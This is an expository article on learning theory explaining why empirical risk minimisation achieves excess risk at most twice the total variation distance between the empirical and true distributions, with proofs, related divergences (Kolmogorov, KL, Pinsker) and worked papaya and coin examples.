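# Empirical risk minimisation and total variation: why the hypothesis that fits a sample best is nearly the best there is

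## Risk, samples and the rule that minimises training error

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule of choosing, from a set of candidate prediction rules, one with the smallest average error on the available sample. It is the basic method of statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule inferred from examples will hold for new cases. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the theory began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s with the support vector machine, a method of pattern recognition. They describe its motivation as partly philosophical, because it concerns what entitles anyone to draw conclusions from empirical data.

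### The learning problem

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the problem with a visitor to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from a fruit's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The visitor buys some papayas, records the colour and softness of each, and tastes them. Each papaya gives one observation z = (x, y), where x is the input (colour and softness) and y is the label (tasty or not). The visitor has to use n such observations to form a rule that predicts the labels of papayas nobody has tasted yet.

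The theory models the island as a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), called the true distribution. P determines which fruits turn up in the market and how often fruits of a given look are tasty. The observations and the future cases on which the learner will use the rule are all independent draws from P. P does not change over time, and the learner does not know it.

Statistical learning theory allows P to be any distribution, whereas classical statistics usually supposes that P belongs to some known family, such as the bell curves, and estimates its parameters. The theory also allows the label to be partly random once the input is given. For example, if 60% of people who are 1.70 m tall are men, then any rule that guesses sex from height alone errs on at least 40% of people of that height. Independence is a stronger assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept it for a large collection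 of digits handwritten by many different people, but reject it for drug discovery, where chemists test only a few compounds and pick them deliberately. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, cites the statistician Peter Grünwald, who thinks that the assumption may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is more sceptical.

A hypothesis, h, is a candidate prediction rule, and the hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules the learner may choose from. The learner fixes H before seeing the data. For the papayas, H might contain every rule that labels a papaya tasty when its colour and softness both fall within certain ranges. Each such rule is a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness.

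To compare hypotheses one needs a loss ℓ(h, z), the penalty that h pays on the observation z. For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions, such as a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements, a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Losses here lie between 0 and 1 unless the text says otherwise. The risk of h is its expected loss on a fresh draw from P:

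R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], with z drawn from P.

Under the 0–1 loss, R(h) is simply the probability that h gets the next case wrong. If the learner ends up with the hypothesis ĥ, its excess risk is

R(ĥ) − min R(h), where the minimum runs over all h in H.

Excess risk compares a rule only with the best rule in the class H, so a learner who considers only bad rules can have zero excess risk and still predict badly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf therefore split the gap in risk between the learned rule and the best possible rule into two parts. The estimation error is the excess risk, and the approximation error is the gap between the best rule in H and the best rule overall. A larger class tends to reduce the approximation error and increase the estimation error. The theory of ERM is mostly about the estimation error.

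### Putting the sample in place of the distribution

Nobody who lacks P can compute R(h). What the learner can compute is the average loss on the sample, the empirical risk or training error:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)].

The average loss R̂(h) is itself an expected loss, taken under the empirical distribution P̂ instead of P. P̂ gives weight 1/n to each of the n observations, so the probability of an event under P̂ is the fraction of the sample in which it occurred. An expectation under P̂ is an average over the sample, so the expected loss of h under P̂ is R̂(h). Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, presents ERM as replacing P with P̂ in the definition of risk and minimising the result.

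In a small invented example of this substitution, papayas are either soft or firm, the second column below gives the true probabilities, and the visitor tastes ten papayas. One hypothesis is that soft papayas are tasty and firm ones are not. Another is that all papayas are tasty.

| Outcome | Probability under P | Number in the sample | Weight under P̂ | Loss of "soft ones are tasty" | Loss of "all are tasty" |
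|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft, tasty | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| soft, not tasty | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| firm, tasty | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| firm, not tasty | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

Weighting the losses by P gives "soft ones are tasty" a risk of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and "all are tasty" a risk of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Weighting the same losses by P̂ gives 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. The order reverses because the sample contains one firm tasty papaya too few and one firm tasteless papaya too many. ERM therefore picks "soft ones are tasty", which has an excess risk of 0.1.

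ERM minimises risk under the empirical distribution P̂ instead of the true distribution P, so any excess risk comes from the difference between them. How much excess risk a difference of a given size can cause depends on how one measures the difference. Total variation distance is one such measure.

### Vapnik's induction principle

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the theory, gave a compact general statement of ERM in his 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. He wrote that most applied problems are easy to state mathematically and hard to turn into algorithms, whereas learning had many algorithms but no clear account of the problem they solved or the principle behind them. His account of the problem has three components. A generator produces inputs independently from a fixed unknown distribution. A supervisor returns a label for each input, possibly at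 random. A learning machine can implement any function from a given set, and its task is to find the one that best approximates the supervisor's responses.

He proposed minimising the empirical risk in place of the risk itself. He called this an "induction principle" because it passes from particular observations to a general rule, and he explicitly assumed that the function with the smallest empirical risk also has a risk close to the smallest attainable. The definition of ERM does not guarantee this.

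ERM covers much of older statistics. Under the squared loss, it is the method of least squares, and if the class contains only constant predictions, it returns the sample mean. Maximum likelihood is ERM with hypotheses that assign probabilities to the possible observations and a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the one that occurred. The average loss is smallest for the hypothesis under which the whole sample was most probable. This loss has no upper limit, so results for losses between 0 and 1 do not apply to it without further restrictions. Franc's university lecture *Predictor Evaluation and Empirical Risk Minimization* also lists logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks trained by back-propagation as instances of ERM. Strictly, ERM is more a criterion than an algorithm. As Sterkenburg points out, it does not specify how to choose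 between hypotheses that tie for the smallest training error, and finding even one of them can be computationally hard. The theory's guarantees hold for any minimiser, however the learner finds it.

Vapnik then asked whether the principle is consistent, meaning that the risk of the chosen hypothesis converges to the smallest risk in the class as the sample grows without limit. He also asked how fast the risk converges, which matters more in practice because every actual sample is finite.

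### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

The natural argument for ERM starts from the law of large numbers, by which the average of independent draws from one distribution converges to the expected value. For example, the average of many rolls of a fair die approaches 3.5. If we fix a hypothesis h before collecting the data, its losses on the n observations are independent draws with expected value R(h), so their average R̂(h) converges to R(h) as n grows.

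The law gives no rate. For that one uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for losses between 0 and 1 and for every sample size n and every ε > 0:

Pr( |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

To obtain a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to the chance of failure δ that one is willing to accept and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is √(3.689/2,000), or about 0.043. If a rule errs on 120 of 1,000 test cases, the interval for its risk is therefore roughly 0.077 to 0.163. Halving the margin takes four times as many observations, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. The formula doesn't depend on P or on the complexity of h.

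The 95% describes the procedure before a sample is drawn. The chance of drawing a sample on which the estimate is off by 0.043 or more is at most 5%. Sterkenburg warns that a conclusion about the particular sample already drawn requires a further step of reasoning.

Vapnik's example of recognising digits in a US Postal Service database shows how Hoeffding's inequality works on real data. A five-layer neural network, trained by minimising empirical risk on 9,709 images, misread 5.1% of 2,007 test images. For n = 2,007 the margin at 95% confidence is 3.0 percentage points, which puts the network's risk between about 2% and 8%, provided that the test images are a random sample and played no part in the training. The interval is wide because the inequality has to cover the least favourable case, a rule that is wrong half the time. For a rule that seldom errs, an approximation based on the actual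 variance of the losses gives a margin of about one percentage point. Franc lists this looseness as the drawback of a bound that is general and easy to compute.

### When the sample selects the hypothesis

The calculation for the postal network used the test images because the network was fixed before anyone looked at them. The same calculation would not have been valid on the 9,709 training images. ERM chooses the hypothesis ĥ in H that does best on the sample, so ĥ depends on the same observations used to score it. Van der Laan separates two sources of randomness in R̂(ĥ), the sample over which one averages and the function being averaged. Hoeffding's inequality deals only with the randomness of the sample.

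Selecting the best of many rules can produce a low training error even when no rule is better than chance. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, unrelated to the inputs, so that every possible rule has risk 0.5. Take 1,000 rules whose predictions were also assigned by independent coin tosses, and test them on ten different inputs. Each rule has probability 1/1,024 of getting all ten labels right, and the probability that at least one of them does is about 62%. ERM would then select such a rule, with a training error of 0. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each rule individually, but it allows a small fraction of the rules to have training errors far below their risk, and ERM tends to select from that fraction.

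With a rich enough class the failure becomes certain. Franc's example has inputs spread uniformly over an interval of the real line and labels that are positive with probability 0.8 whatever the input. The best rule says "positive" everywhere and has risk 0.2. Now consider a rule built from the sample, the memoriser:

h(x) = yᵢ if x equals some xᵢ in the sample; otherwise h(x) = "negative".

Since the inputs are continuous, the observations all have different x values with probability one, so the memoriser reproduces every label in the sample. Its training error is therefore 0, the lowest possible, and ERM may choose it. A new input matches one of the n stored points with probability zero, so the memoriser predicts "negative" on new cases and is wrong whenever the label is positive, which gives it a risk of 0.8. If H contains both the memorisers and the rule "always positive", which has a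 risk of 0.2, the memoriser's excess risk is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. More data do not help, because even a million stored points have total probability zero.

A hypothesis with risk 0.8 that is fixed before the sample is drawn has probability 0.2^n of making no mistakes on n observations, which is practically zero for n = 1,000. The memoriser also has risk 0.8, but it never makes a mistake on the sample, because a new memoriser is built from each sample.

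Memorising can fail even when the labels contain no noise. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf build a similar rule for a problem in which the label is always positive for inputs of 0.5 or more and negative below. Their memoriser predicts "positive" at every point it has not seen, so its risk is 1/2, the same as random guessing, even though a perfect rule exists. A memoriser also need not be a look-up table. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define one for the papaya example and ask readers, as an exercise, to write it as a polynomial with a threshold. A learner who allows polynomials of every degree therefore includes memorisers in the class without intending to.

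Storing the sample does not necessarily make a rule bad, either. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest stored input. Its training error is also 0, but in Franc's problem its risk is about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, the probability that a new input's label differs from its neighbour's. Training error does not distinguish this rule from the memoriser, whose risk is 0.8, and it ranks both above the rule with the lowest risk.

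What ERM needs, then, is a sample on which the empirical risks of all the hypotheses in H are accurate together. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes such a sample with the phrase "what you see is what you get". In symbols, the uniform deviation

sup |R̂(h) − R(h)|, taken over all h in H,

has to be small, where sup can be read as "the largest value of". In the memoriser's class it is at least 0.8 on every sample of every size, although for each single hypothesis in that class the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Vapnik reduced both of his questions to this quantity, and held that its convergence to zero is necessary for the consistency of ERM as well as sufficient.

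## Total variation distance and the errors it bounds

Total variation distance (TV) depends only on the two distributions, P and P̂, whereas the uniform deviation also depends on the hypothesis class and the loss. For losses between 0 and 1, TV is at least as large as the uniform deviation, so if P̂ is close to P in TV, every hypothesis has an empirical risk close to its true risk.

### The largest gap in probability

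An event is a set of possible outcomes, such as "the papaya is firm". The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A.

TV is 0 if P and Q are identical, and 1 if some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, consider it the natural measure of error for an estimated distribution, because people use such an estimate to work out probabilities. If the estimate is within TV distance ε of the true distribution, each of those probabilities is wrong by at most ε.

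As an example, suppose that two markets sell unripe, ripe and overripe papayas in different proportions.

| Outcome | P (first market) | Q (second market) | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| unripe | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| ripe | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| overripe | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Three outcomes form eight events. The empty event and the event that contains every outcome each have a gap of 0. "Unripe" and its complement, "ripe or overripe", each have a gap of 0.1, as do "overripe" and its complement. "Ripe" and its complement each have a gap of 0.2, the largest, so TV(P, Q) = 0.2.

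Checking every event soon becomes impractical, since 20 outcomes already form more than a million events. Scheffé's identity, which Devroye and Györfi credit to a paper of 1947, replaces the search with a sum over outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

For the two markets this is ½ · (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2, as before.

To prove the identity, let B be the set of outcomes x for which P(x) ≥ Q(x). For any event A, P(A) − Q(A) is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the outcomes in A. Removing from A the outcomes outside B removes only negative terms, and adding the rest of B adds only terms that are positive or zero. Therefore P(A) − Q(A) is at most P(B) − Q(B), the total surplus of P over Q. By the same argument, Q(A) − P(A) is at most the total surplus of Q over P outside B. The two surpluses are equal because P and Q each sum to 1. Each surplus therefore equals TV, and the sum of the absolute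 differences, which is the two surpluses added together, is twice TV.

This is the proof in *Introduction to Markov Chain Mixing*, a textbook chapter that covers distributions with finitely many outcomes. For distributions with densities, Devroye and Györfi prove the same identity with an integral in place of the sum.

Some authors leave out the ½. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, mention "total variation distance" as a name for the full sum, which runs from 0 to 2. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, also warn that some definitions are twice as large. Mixing the two conventions makes an error bound wrong by a factor of two.

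The total variation of a function, unlike TV distance, measures how much the graph of a single function rises and falls. A histogram of P with bars of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.2, so its total variation from the first bar to the last is 0.5. With the bars in the order 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, it would be 0.3. TV distance compares two distributions and does not depend on the order of the outcomes.

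### From events to expected losses

TV is a statement about probabilities, whereas risk is an expected value. The following lemma connects them. If all values of a function f lie between a and b, then

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ (b − a) · TV(P, Q),

where E_P and E_Q are the expected values under P and Q.

The difference between the expected values is the sum of f(x) · [P(x) − Q(x)] over all outcomes. The differences P(x) − Q(x) add up to zero, so subtracting the constant a from f leaves the total unchanged:

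E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = Σ (f(x) − a) · [P(x) − Q(x)].

Since f(x) − a is never negative, the terms with P(x) < Q(x) are negative or zero, and dropping them cannot lower the sum. In the remaining terms, f(x) − a is at most b − a, and the differences P(x) − Q(x) add up to the surplus of P over Q, which equals TV(P, Q). The sum is therefore at most (b − a) · TV(P, Q). Exchanging P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction.

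The bound is exact for the function that equals b wherever P(x) ≥ Q(x) and a elsewhere. In the market example, with values between 0 and 1, this function is 1 for ripe papayas and 0 for the others. Its expected values are 0.5 and 0.3, which differ by exactly 0.2. Other functions can have a much smaller error. For example, a function that equals 1 for unripe papayas, 0.5 for ripe ones and 0 for overripe ones has an expected value of 0.45 in both markets.

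The lemma appears in the literature with different constants. *Introduction to Markov Chain Mixing* states it for functions between −1 and 1, an interval of length 2, so the gap is at most 2 · TV. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, likewise have a factor of 2C for functions between −C and C. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, bound the error in risk by C times the un-halved distance, which is twice the lemma's bound for losses between 0 and C. They do not subtract a constant first. That step requires both distributions to have a total probability of 1, and their result also covers approximations with a different total.

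For learning, f is the loss of a hypothesis. Once h is fixed, ℓ(h, z) is a function of the observation z with values between 0 and 1. With P̂ in place of Q, the lemma becomes

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ TV(P̂, P) for every hypothesis h.

The right-hand side does not depend on h, so the same bound holds for every hypothesis in H. The uniform deviation is therefore at most TV(P̂, P), even if H contains every possible rule.

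Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the lemma has no chance of failure. It holds for every sample, even when the learner used that sample to select the hypothesis. It therefore applies to the memoriser, whose training error of 0 and risk of 0.8 imply that TV(P̂, P) is at least 0.8 on every sample. The lemma is of little use in that problem because the distance is so large.

In the earlier example of ten tasted papayas, P and P̂ differ by 0.1 in TV. The empirical risk of "soft ones are tasty" is 0.1 too low and that of "all are tasty" is 0.1 too high, so both errors are as large as the lemma permits. The resulting excess risk of 0.1 is within the general limit of 2ε = 0.2.

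### Changing a fraction of the draws

TV also has a direct interpretation in terms of samples. A coupling of P and Q is a random procedure that produces a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. X and Y may depend on each other in any way. If P and Q both describe a fair coin, one coupling tosses two separate coins, which disagree half the time. Another tosses a single coin and records the result twice, so that X and Y never disagree. *Introduction to Markov Chain Mixing* uses this example and then proves that

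TV(P, Q) = min Pr(X ≠ Y), taken over all couplings of P and Q.

In any coupling (X, Y) of P and Q, X and Y differ with probability at least TV. For any event A, P(A) − Q(A) is at most the probability that X is in A while Y is not, and X and Y differ whenever that happens.

One coupling that reaches the minimum uses the overlap of P and Q, which is the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) for each outcome x. For the two markets, the overlap is 0.2 for unripe, 0.3 for ripe and 0.3 for overripe papayas, which adds up to 0.8, or 1 − TV. With probability 0.8, X and Y are the same papaya, drawn in proportion to the overlap. With probability 0.2, X is ripe, the only outcome for which P exceeds Q, and Y is unripe or overripe with equal chances. X is then ripe with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, as P requires, and Y is unripe with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, as Q requires. X and Y differ only in the second case.

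Devroye and Györfi apply the construction to whole samples. It turns n independent draws from P into n independent draws from Q by changing a fraction TV(P, Q) of them on average, which is the smallest fraction possible. For 100 papayas from the first market, that means replacing about 20 ripe ones with unripe or overripe ones. The number varies from sample to sample, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

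When Q is the empirical distribution P̂, a draw from Q is a random pick from the sample. If TV(P̂, P) is 0.1, we can pair fresh observations from P with such picks so that the two agree 90% of the time.

Coupling also gives a shorter proof of the lemma. The difference f(X) − f(Y) is zero when X = Y and at most b − a in size otherwise, so its expected value is at most (b − a) · Pr(X ≠ Y). With the best coupling, this bound equals (b − a) · TV(P, Q).

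Robust statistics studies methods that tolerate corrupted data. In the corruption model of *Robust Sparse Estimation Tasks in High Dimensions* (2017), an adversary inspects a sample and then changes a fraction ε of it arbitrarily. Up to constant factors, this adversary can imitate sampling from any distribution within TV distance ε of the intended one.

### Kolmogorov distance

Kolmogorov distance compares two distributions of a single number by taking the largest gap in probability over events of the form "the number is at most x". TV takes the largest gap over all events, so Kolmogorov distance is never larger than TV (Ross, 2011, *Fundamentals of Stein's method*).

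The Kolmogorov distance can be far smaller than the TV distance. Gibbs and Su give the example of a binomial count, such as the number of heads in n coin tosses, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As n grows, its distribution approaches the normal distribution (the bell curve) in Kolmogorov distance, which is already about 0.04 for 100 tosses of a fair coin. But the TV distance is 1 for every n, because the rescaled count always equals one of finitely many values (101 of them for 100 tosses), and a normally distributed number has probability zero of equalling any of them.

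A hypothesis that errs on exactly those 101 values has a risk of 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second. A Kolmogorov distance of 0.04 limits the error in risk to about 0.04 for hypotheses that err on one side of a threshold, but it does not do so for this hypothesis.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence and Pinsker's inequality

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, compares distributions through the ratios of their probabilities:

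KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because exchanging P and Q changes the result. For the two markets, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.088 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.083. KL divergence also has no upper limit, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite if some outcome has positive probability under P and none under Q. For example, if one papaya in 1,000 is of a rare variety and the sample contains none, KL(P‖P̂) is infinite, although TV(P̂, P) may be as small as 0.001.

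Gibbs and Su use an example with ten outcomes to show that KL divergence, unlike TV, depends on how surplus probability is spread. One distribution gives probability 0.6 to a single outcome and 0.1 to each of four others. Another gives 0.2 to each of five outcomes. Both have a TV distance of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, which gives 0.1 to all ten, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 for the first and 0.693 for the second.

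Pinsker's inequality relates the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 ).

For the markets, the right-hand side is about 0.21, only slightly more than the true value of 0.2. The constant in the inequality changes when the distance is defined without the factor of ½. *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) writes |P − Q| for the full sum of absolute differences, so the inequality becomes ½ · |P − Q|² ≤ KL(P‖Q) in natural logarithms.

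The proof first merges the outcomes into two groups, the set B where P(x) ≥ Q(x) and its complement. Merging leaves TV unchanged and cannot increase KL divergence, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. Let p and q be the probabilities of B under P and Q, so that TV = p − q. Now hold p fixed and consider KL − 2(p − q)² as a function of q. Its derivative is

(q − p) · [ 1/(q(1 − q)) − 4 ].

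Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the bracket is never negative. The function therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. Its minimum, at q = p, is 0, so KL is at least 2(p − q)², which equals 2 · TV².

A small KL divergence thus guarantees a small TV, but the rare papaya example shows that a small TV does not guarantee a small KL. Pinsker's inequality gives no information once KL reaches 2, because its bound is then at least 1 and TV never exceeds 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), in that range. At KL = 2 it limits TV to 0.93.

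### Rare outcomes with very large losses

The lemma multiplies TV by b − a, the range of the loss, so a small TV does not guarantee a small excess risk when the range is large. Suppose one papaya in 1,000 is poisonous. The rule "always eat" has a loss of 0 on a safe fruit and 5,000 on a poisonous one, and the rule "never eat" has a loss of 1 on every fruit. Their risks are 5 and 1. A sample of 500 papayas contains no poisonous fruit with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. On such a sample "always eat" has an empirical risk of 0, so ERM selects it over "never eat". The excess risk is then 4, although the TV distance is only 0.001, the probability of a poisonous fruit that is missing from P̂.

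The lemma still holds here, since 5,000 × 0.001 is 5, which is exactly the error in the risk of "always eat". Dividing all losses by 5,000 would put them between 0 and 1 and reduce the error to 0.001. But the risk of "never eat" would then be 0.0002, so the error would still be large enough to reverse the order of the two rules.

If losses have no upper limit, TV alone does not bound the error. Gibbs and Su cite an example by Dudley in which a quantity equals n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Its TV distance from a quantity that is always 0 is 1/n, which vanishes as n grows, but the expected values always differ by 1. If the quantity takes the value n² instead of n, this difference grows without limit while TV still goes to zero. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, requires a robust quantity to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution.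 When TV measures the change in the distribution, an expected loss with range b − a meets this condition with the multiple b − a, but an expected loss without a limit may not meet it for any multiple.

Many common losses are of this kind. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists the squared and absolute losses for numerical predictions and the cross-entropy loss for classification. The range of the data often limits the loss. If birth weights and predictions all lie between 0 and 6 kg, the squared loss is at most 36. The same paper uses a weaker assumption, that each hypothesis has its own limit on a bounded set of inputs. The lemma then gives each hypothesis its own margin of error, but there may be no single margin for the whole class.

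Capping the loss also restores the lemma, but it can change which hypothesis is best. With a cap of 100, "always eat" has an expected capped loss of 0.1 and beats "never eat" even when the learner knows P exactly.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. According to *CASP* (2026), no uniform-convergence bound that holds for every distribution exists for families of losses with unlimited range. One substitute is a limit on the average squared loss. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the best coupling of P and Q gives

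|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ ( √E_P[f²] + √E_Q[f²] ) · √TV(P, Q).

For "always eat", the average squared loss is 25,000 under P and 0 under P̂, and the bound is 158.1 × 0.0316, which is again 5. This bound shrinks only with the square root of TV, so halving it requires cutting TV to a quarter. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) assumes even less to bound the risks of a whole class. It assumes that the losses are non-negative and that the average of the loss raised to some power p, with p above 1 and at most 2, has a common upper limit for all hypotheses. For p below 2, this allows losses with infinite variance.

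## The 2ε guarantee, step by step

When losses lie between 0 and 1 and P̂ is within TV distance ε of P, every hypothesis has an empirical risk within ε of its true risk. ERM can still choose a hypothesis that is not the best in H, because an unlucky sample may make a worse hypothesis look up to ε better than it is and the best one look up to ε worse. These two errors add up to at most 2ε, so the true risk of the chosen hypothesis is at most 2ε above that of the best.

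### The theorem

The theorem holds for any distribution that stands in for P, whether or not it comes from a sample. Let Q be such a distribution, with TV(P, Q) ≤ ε, and let R_Q(h) be the expected loss of h under Q. If ĥ minimises R_Q over H, then

R(ĥ) ≤ min R(h) + 2ε, where the minimum runs over all h in H.

If Q is the empirical distribution P̂, then R_Q is the empirical risk and ĥ is the hypothesis that ERM selects.

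*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves the theorem for a stand-in that comes from a model of human behaviour. The paper is about strategic classification, in which people change their details to get a favourable decision from a classifier, as job applicants might. A developer can allow for this by training the classifier on predicted responses. The usual prediction assumes that people respond rationally, and the paper proposes one that includes biases such as loss aversion. P describes how people actually respond, and each prediction is a different Q. A classifier that minimises expected loss under either prediction has an excess risk of at most twice the TV distance between that prediction and actual behaviour.

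### The proof

Let h* be a hypothesis with the smallest risk in H. For Q = P̂, the proof combines three inequalities:

- R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε, because the sample underestimates the risk of ĥ by at most ε.
- R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h*), because ĥ has the smallest empirical risk in H and h* belongs to H.
- R̂(h*) ≤ R(h*) + ε, because the sample overestimates the risk of h* by at most ε.

Joined together, they give

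R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

For any other stand-in, R_Q takes the place of R̂ throughout.

The lemma on bounded functions gives both bounds of ε. It applies to ĥ because it holds for every hypothesis on every sample. If the risks in H approach a lowest value that no hypothesis reaches, we can choose h* with risk as close to that value as we like, and the same 2ε bound follows.

The proof contains no statement about probability and does not assume that the observations are independent. It would hold even if the visitor picked the papayas deliberately, provided their empirical distribution was within ε of P. Independence matters for showing that a small ε is likely.

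Sterkenburg uses the same chain of inequalities to justify ERM. Every hypothesis h has a risk of at most R̂(h) + ε, with the same ε for every h, so the hypothesis with the smallest empirical risk also has the smallest upper bound on its risk.

The inequalities also show that the smallest training error, R̂(ĥ), is within ε of the smallest risk in H, R(h*). R(h*) is at most R(ĥ), which is at most R̂(ĥ) + ε, and R̂(ĥ) is at most R̂(h*), which is at most R(h*) + ε. The risk of the chosen hypothesis, R(ĥ), is also within ε of R̂(ĥ). For example, if the smallest training error is 0.30 and ε is 0.05, both risks lie between 0.25 and 0.35.

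### Representative samples

The proof uses TV only to limit the errors in the empirical risks of hypotheses in H. Any other reason for believing that the uniform deviation is at most ε would do just as well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a sample ε-representative if

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H.

Whether a sample is representative in this sense depends on the hypothesis class and the loss as well as on P. By their Lemma 4.2, ERM has an excess risk of at most ε if the sample is ε/2-representative. This is the same result as the 2ε guarantee, but they start from the excess risk the learner will accept and halve it. A learner who wants an excess risk of at most 0.02 needs a uniform deviation of at most 0.01. The factor of 2 matters for sample size because, by Hoeffding's inequality, halving the margin for a single hypothesis takes four times as many observations.

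A sample within TV distance ε of P is ε-representative for every class and every loss between 0 and 1, but a sample can be ε-representative for a particular class without being that close to P. In the problem where a memoriser has a training error of 0 and a risk of 0.8, TV(P̂, P) is at least 0.8 on every sample. Suppose the class contains only "always positive" and "always negative", and exactly 80% of the labels in the sample are positive. Both empirical risks then equal the true risks, so the uniform deviation is 0 and ERM chooses the better rule.

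### A coin for which the bound is exact

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.55, and H contains two hypotheses, one that always predicts heads and one that always predicts tails. Under the 0–1 loss, their risks are 0.45 and 0.55. If half of the tosses in the sample are heads, P̂ gives heads a probability of 0.50, so TV(P̂, P) is 0.05. Both hypotheses then have an empirical risk of 0.50, and ERM may return either. If it returns the one that predicts tails, the excess risk is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, which is exactly 2ε for ε = 0.05.

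With a heads probability of ½ + ε, the same argument gives an excess risk of 2ε for any ε below ½. The example also works without a tie. If the heads probability is 0.55 and the sample has 500 heads and 501 tails, ERM must choose "tails". TV is then about 0.0505, and the excess risk of 0.10 is 1.98 times as large. Longer samples with one extra tail bring the ratio as close to 2 as we like, so no smaller factor would be valid, even for a learner that always breaks ties correctly.

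Such samples are not especially rare. In 100 tosses of this coin, the probability of exactly 50 heads is about 5%, and the probability of fewer than 50 is about 13%.

Replacing ERM with another deterministic rule would not help a learner who knows only the sample and ε. The evenly split sample is also at distance 0.05 from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.45, for which "tails" is the better prediction. Whichever hypothesis the rule returns, its excess risk is 0.10 for one of the two coins. A learner who picks "heads" or "tails" with equal probability has an expected excess risk of 0.05 for either coin.

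The bound is a worst case, so a closer stand-in can lead to a worse choice than a more distant one. For the coin with a heads probability of 0.55, a stand-in with a heads probability of 0.49 is at distance 0.06 and leads the learner to choose "tails", while one with a heads probability of 0.90 is at distance 0.35 and leads to the correct choice. *Beyond Rational Illusion* argues that a prediction of behaviour closer to the truth in TV gives a stronger guarantee than the rational model. This is correct, but the resulting classifier does not necessarily have a lower risk.

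### Which errors cause excess risk

In the earlier example of ten tasted papayas, the excess risk was only 0.1, although ε was also 0.1 and both empirical risks were wrong by the full amount. An exact formula explains the difference from the coin:

R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(ĥ) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)].

The three brackets are 0.05, 0 and 0.05 for the coin, and 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 for the papayas. The middle bracket is minus the amount by which ĥ beats h* on the sample. The two coin hypotheses tied, but "soft ones are tasty" beat "all are tasty" by 0.1, which cancelled half of the combined error of 0.2 from the first and third brackets.

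The middle bracket is never positive, so we can drop it. The excess risk is then at most the underestimate of the risk of ĥ plus the overestimate of the risk of h*. Van der Laan calls this the basic inequality. Errors in the opposite directions count as negative and reduce the total. If a sample contains unusually difficult cases that raise both empirical risks by 0.05, the two errors cancel.

The error for ĥ is also harder to control than the error for h*. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to h*, which does not depend on the sample, but not to ĥ. The usual approach for ĥ is to bound the error for all of H at once, which van der Laan describes as simple but loose. When ĥ is close to h*, the two have similar losses on most observations, so most of their errors cancel. A bound that uses the largest error in H ignores this cancellation.

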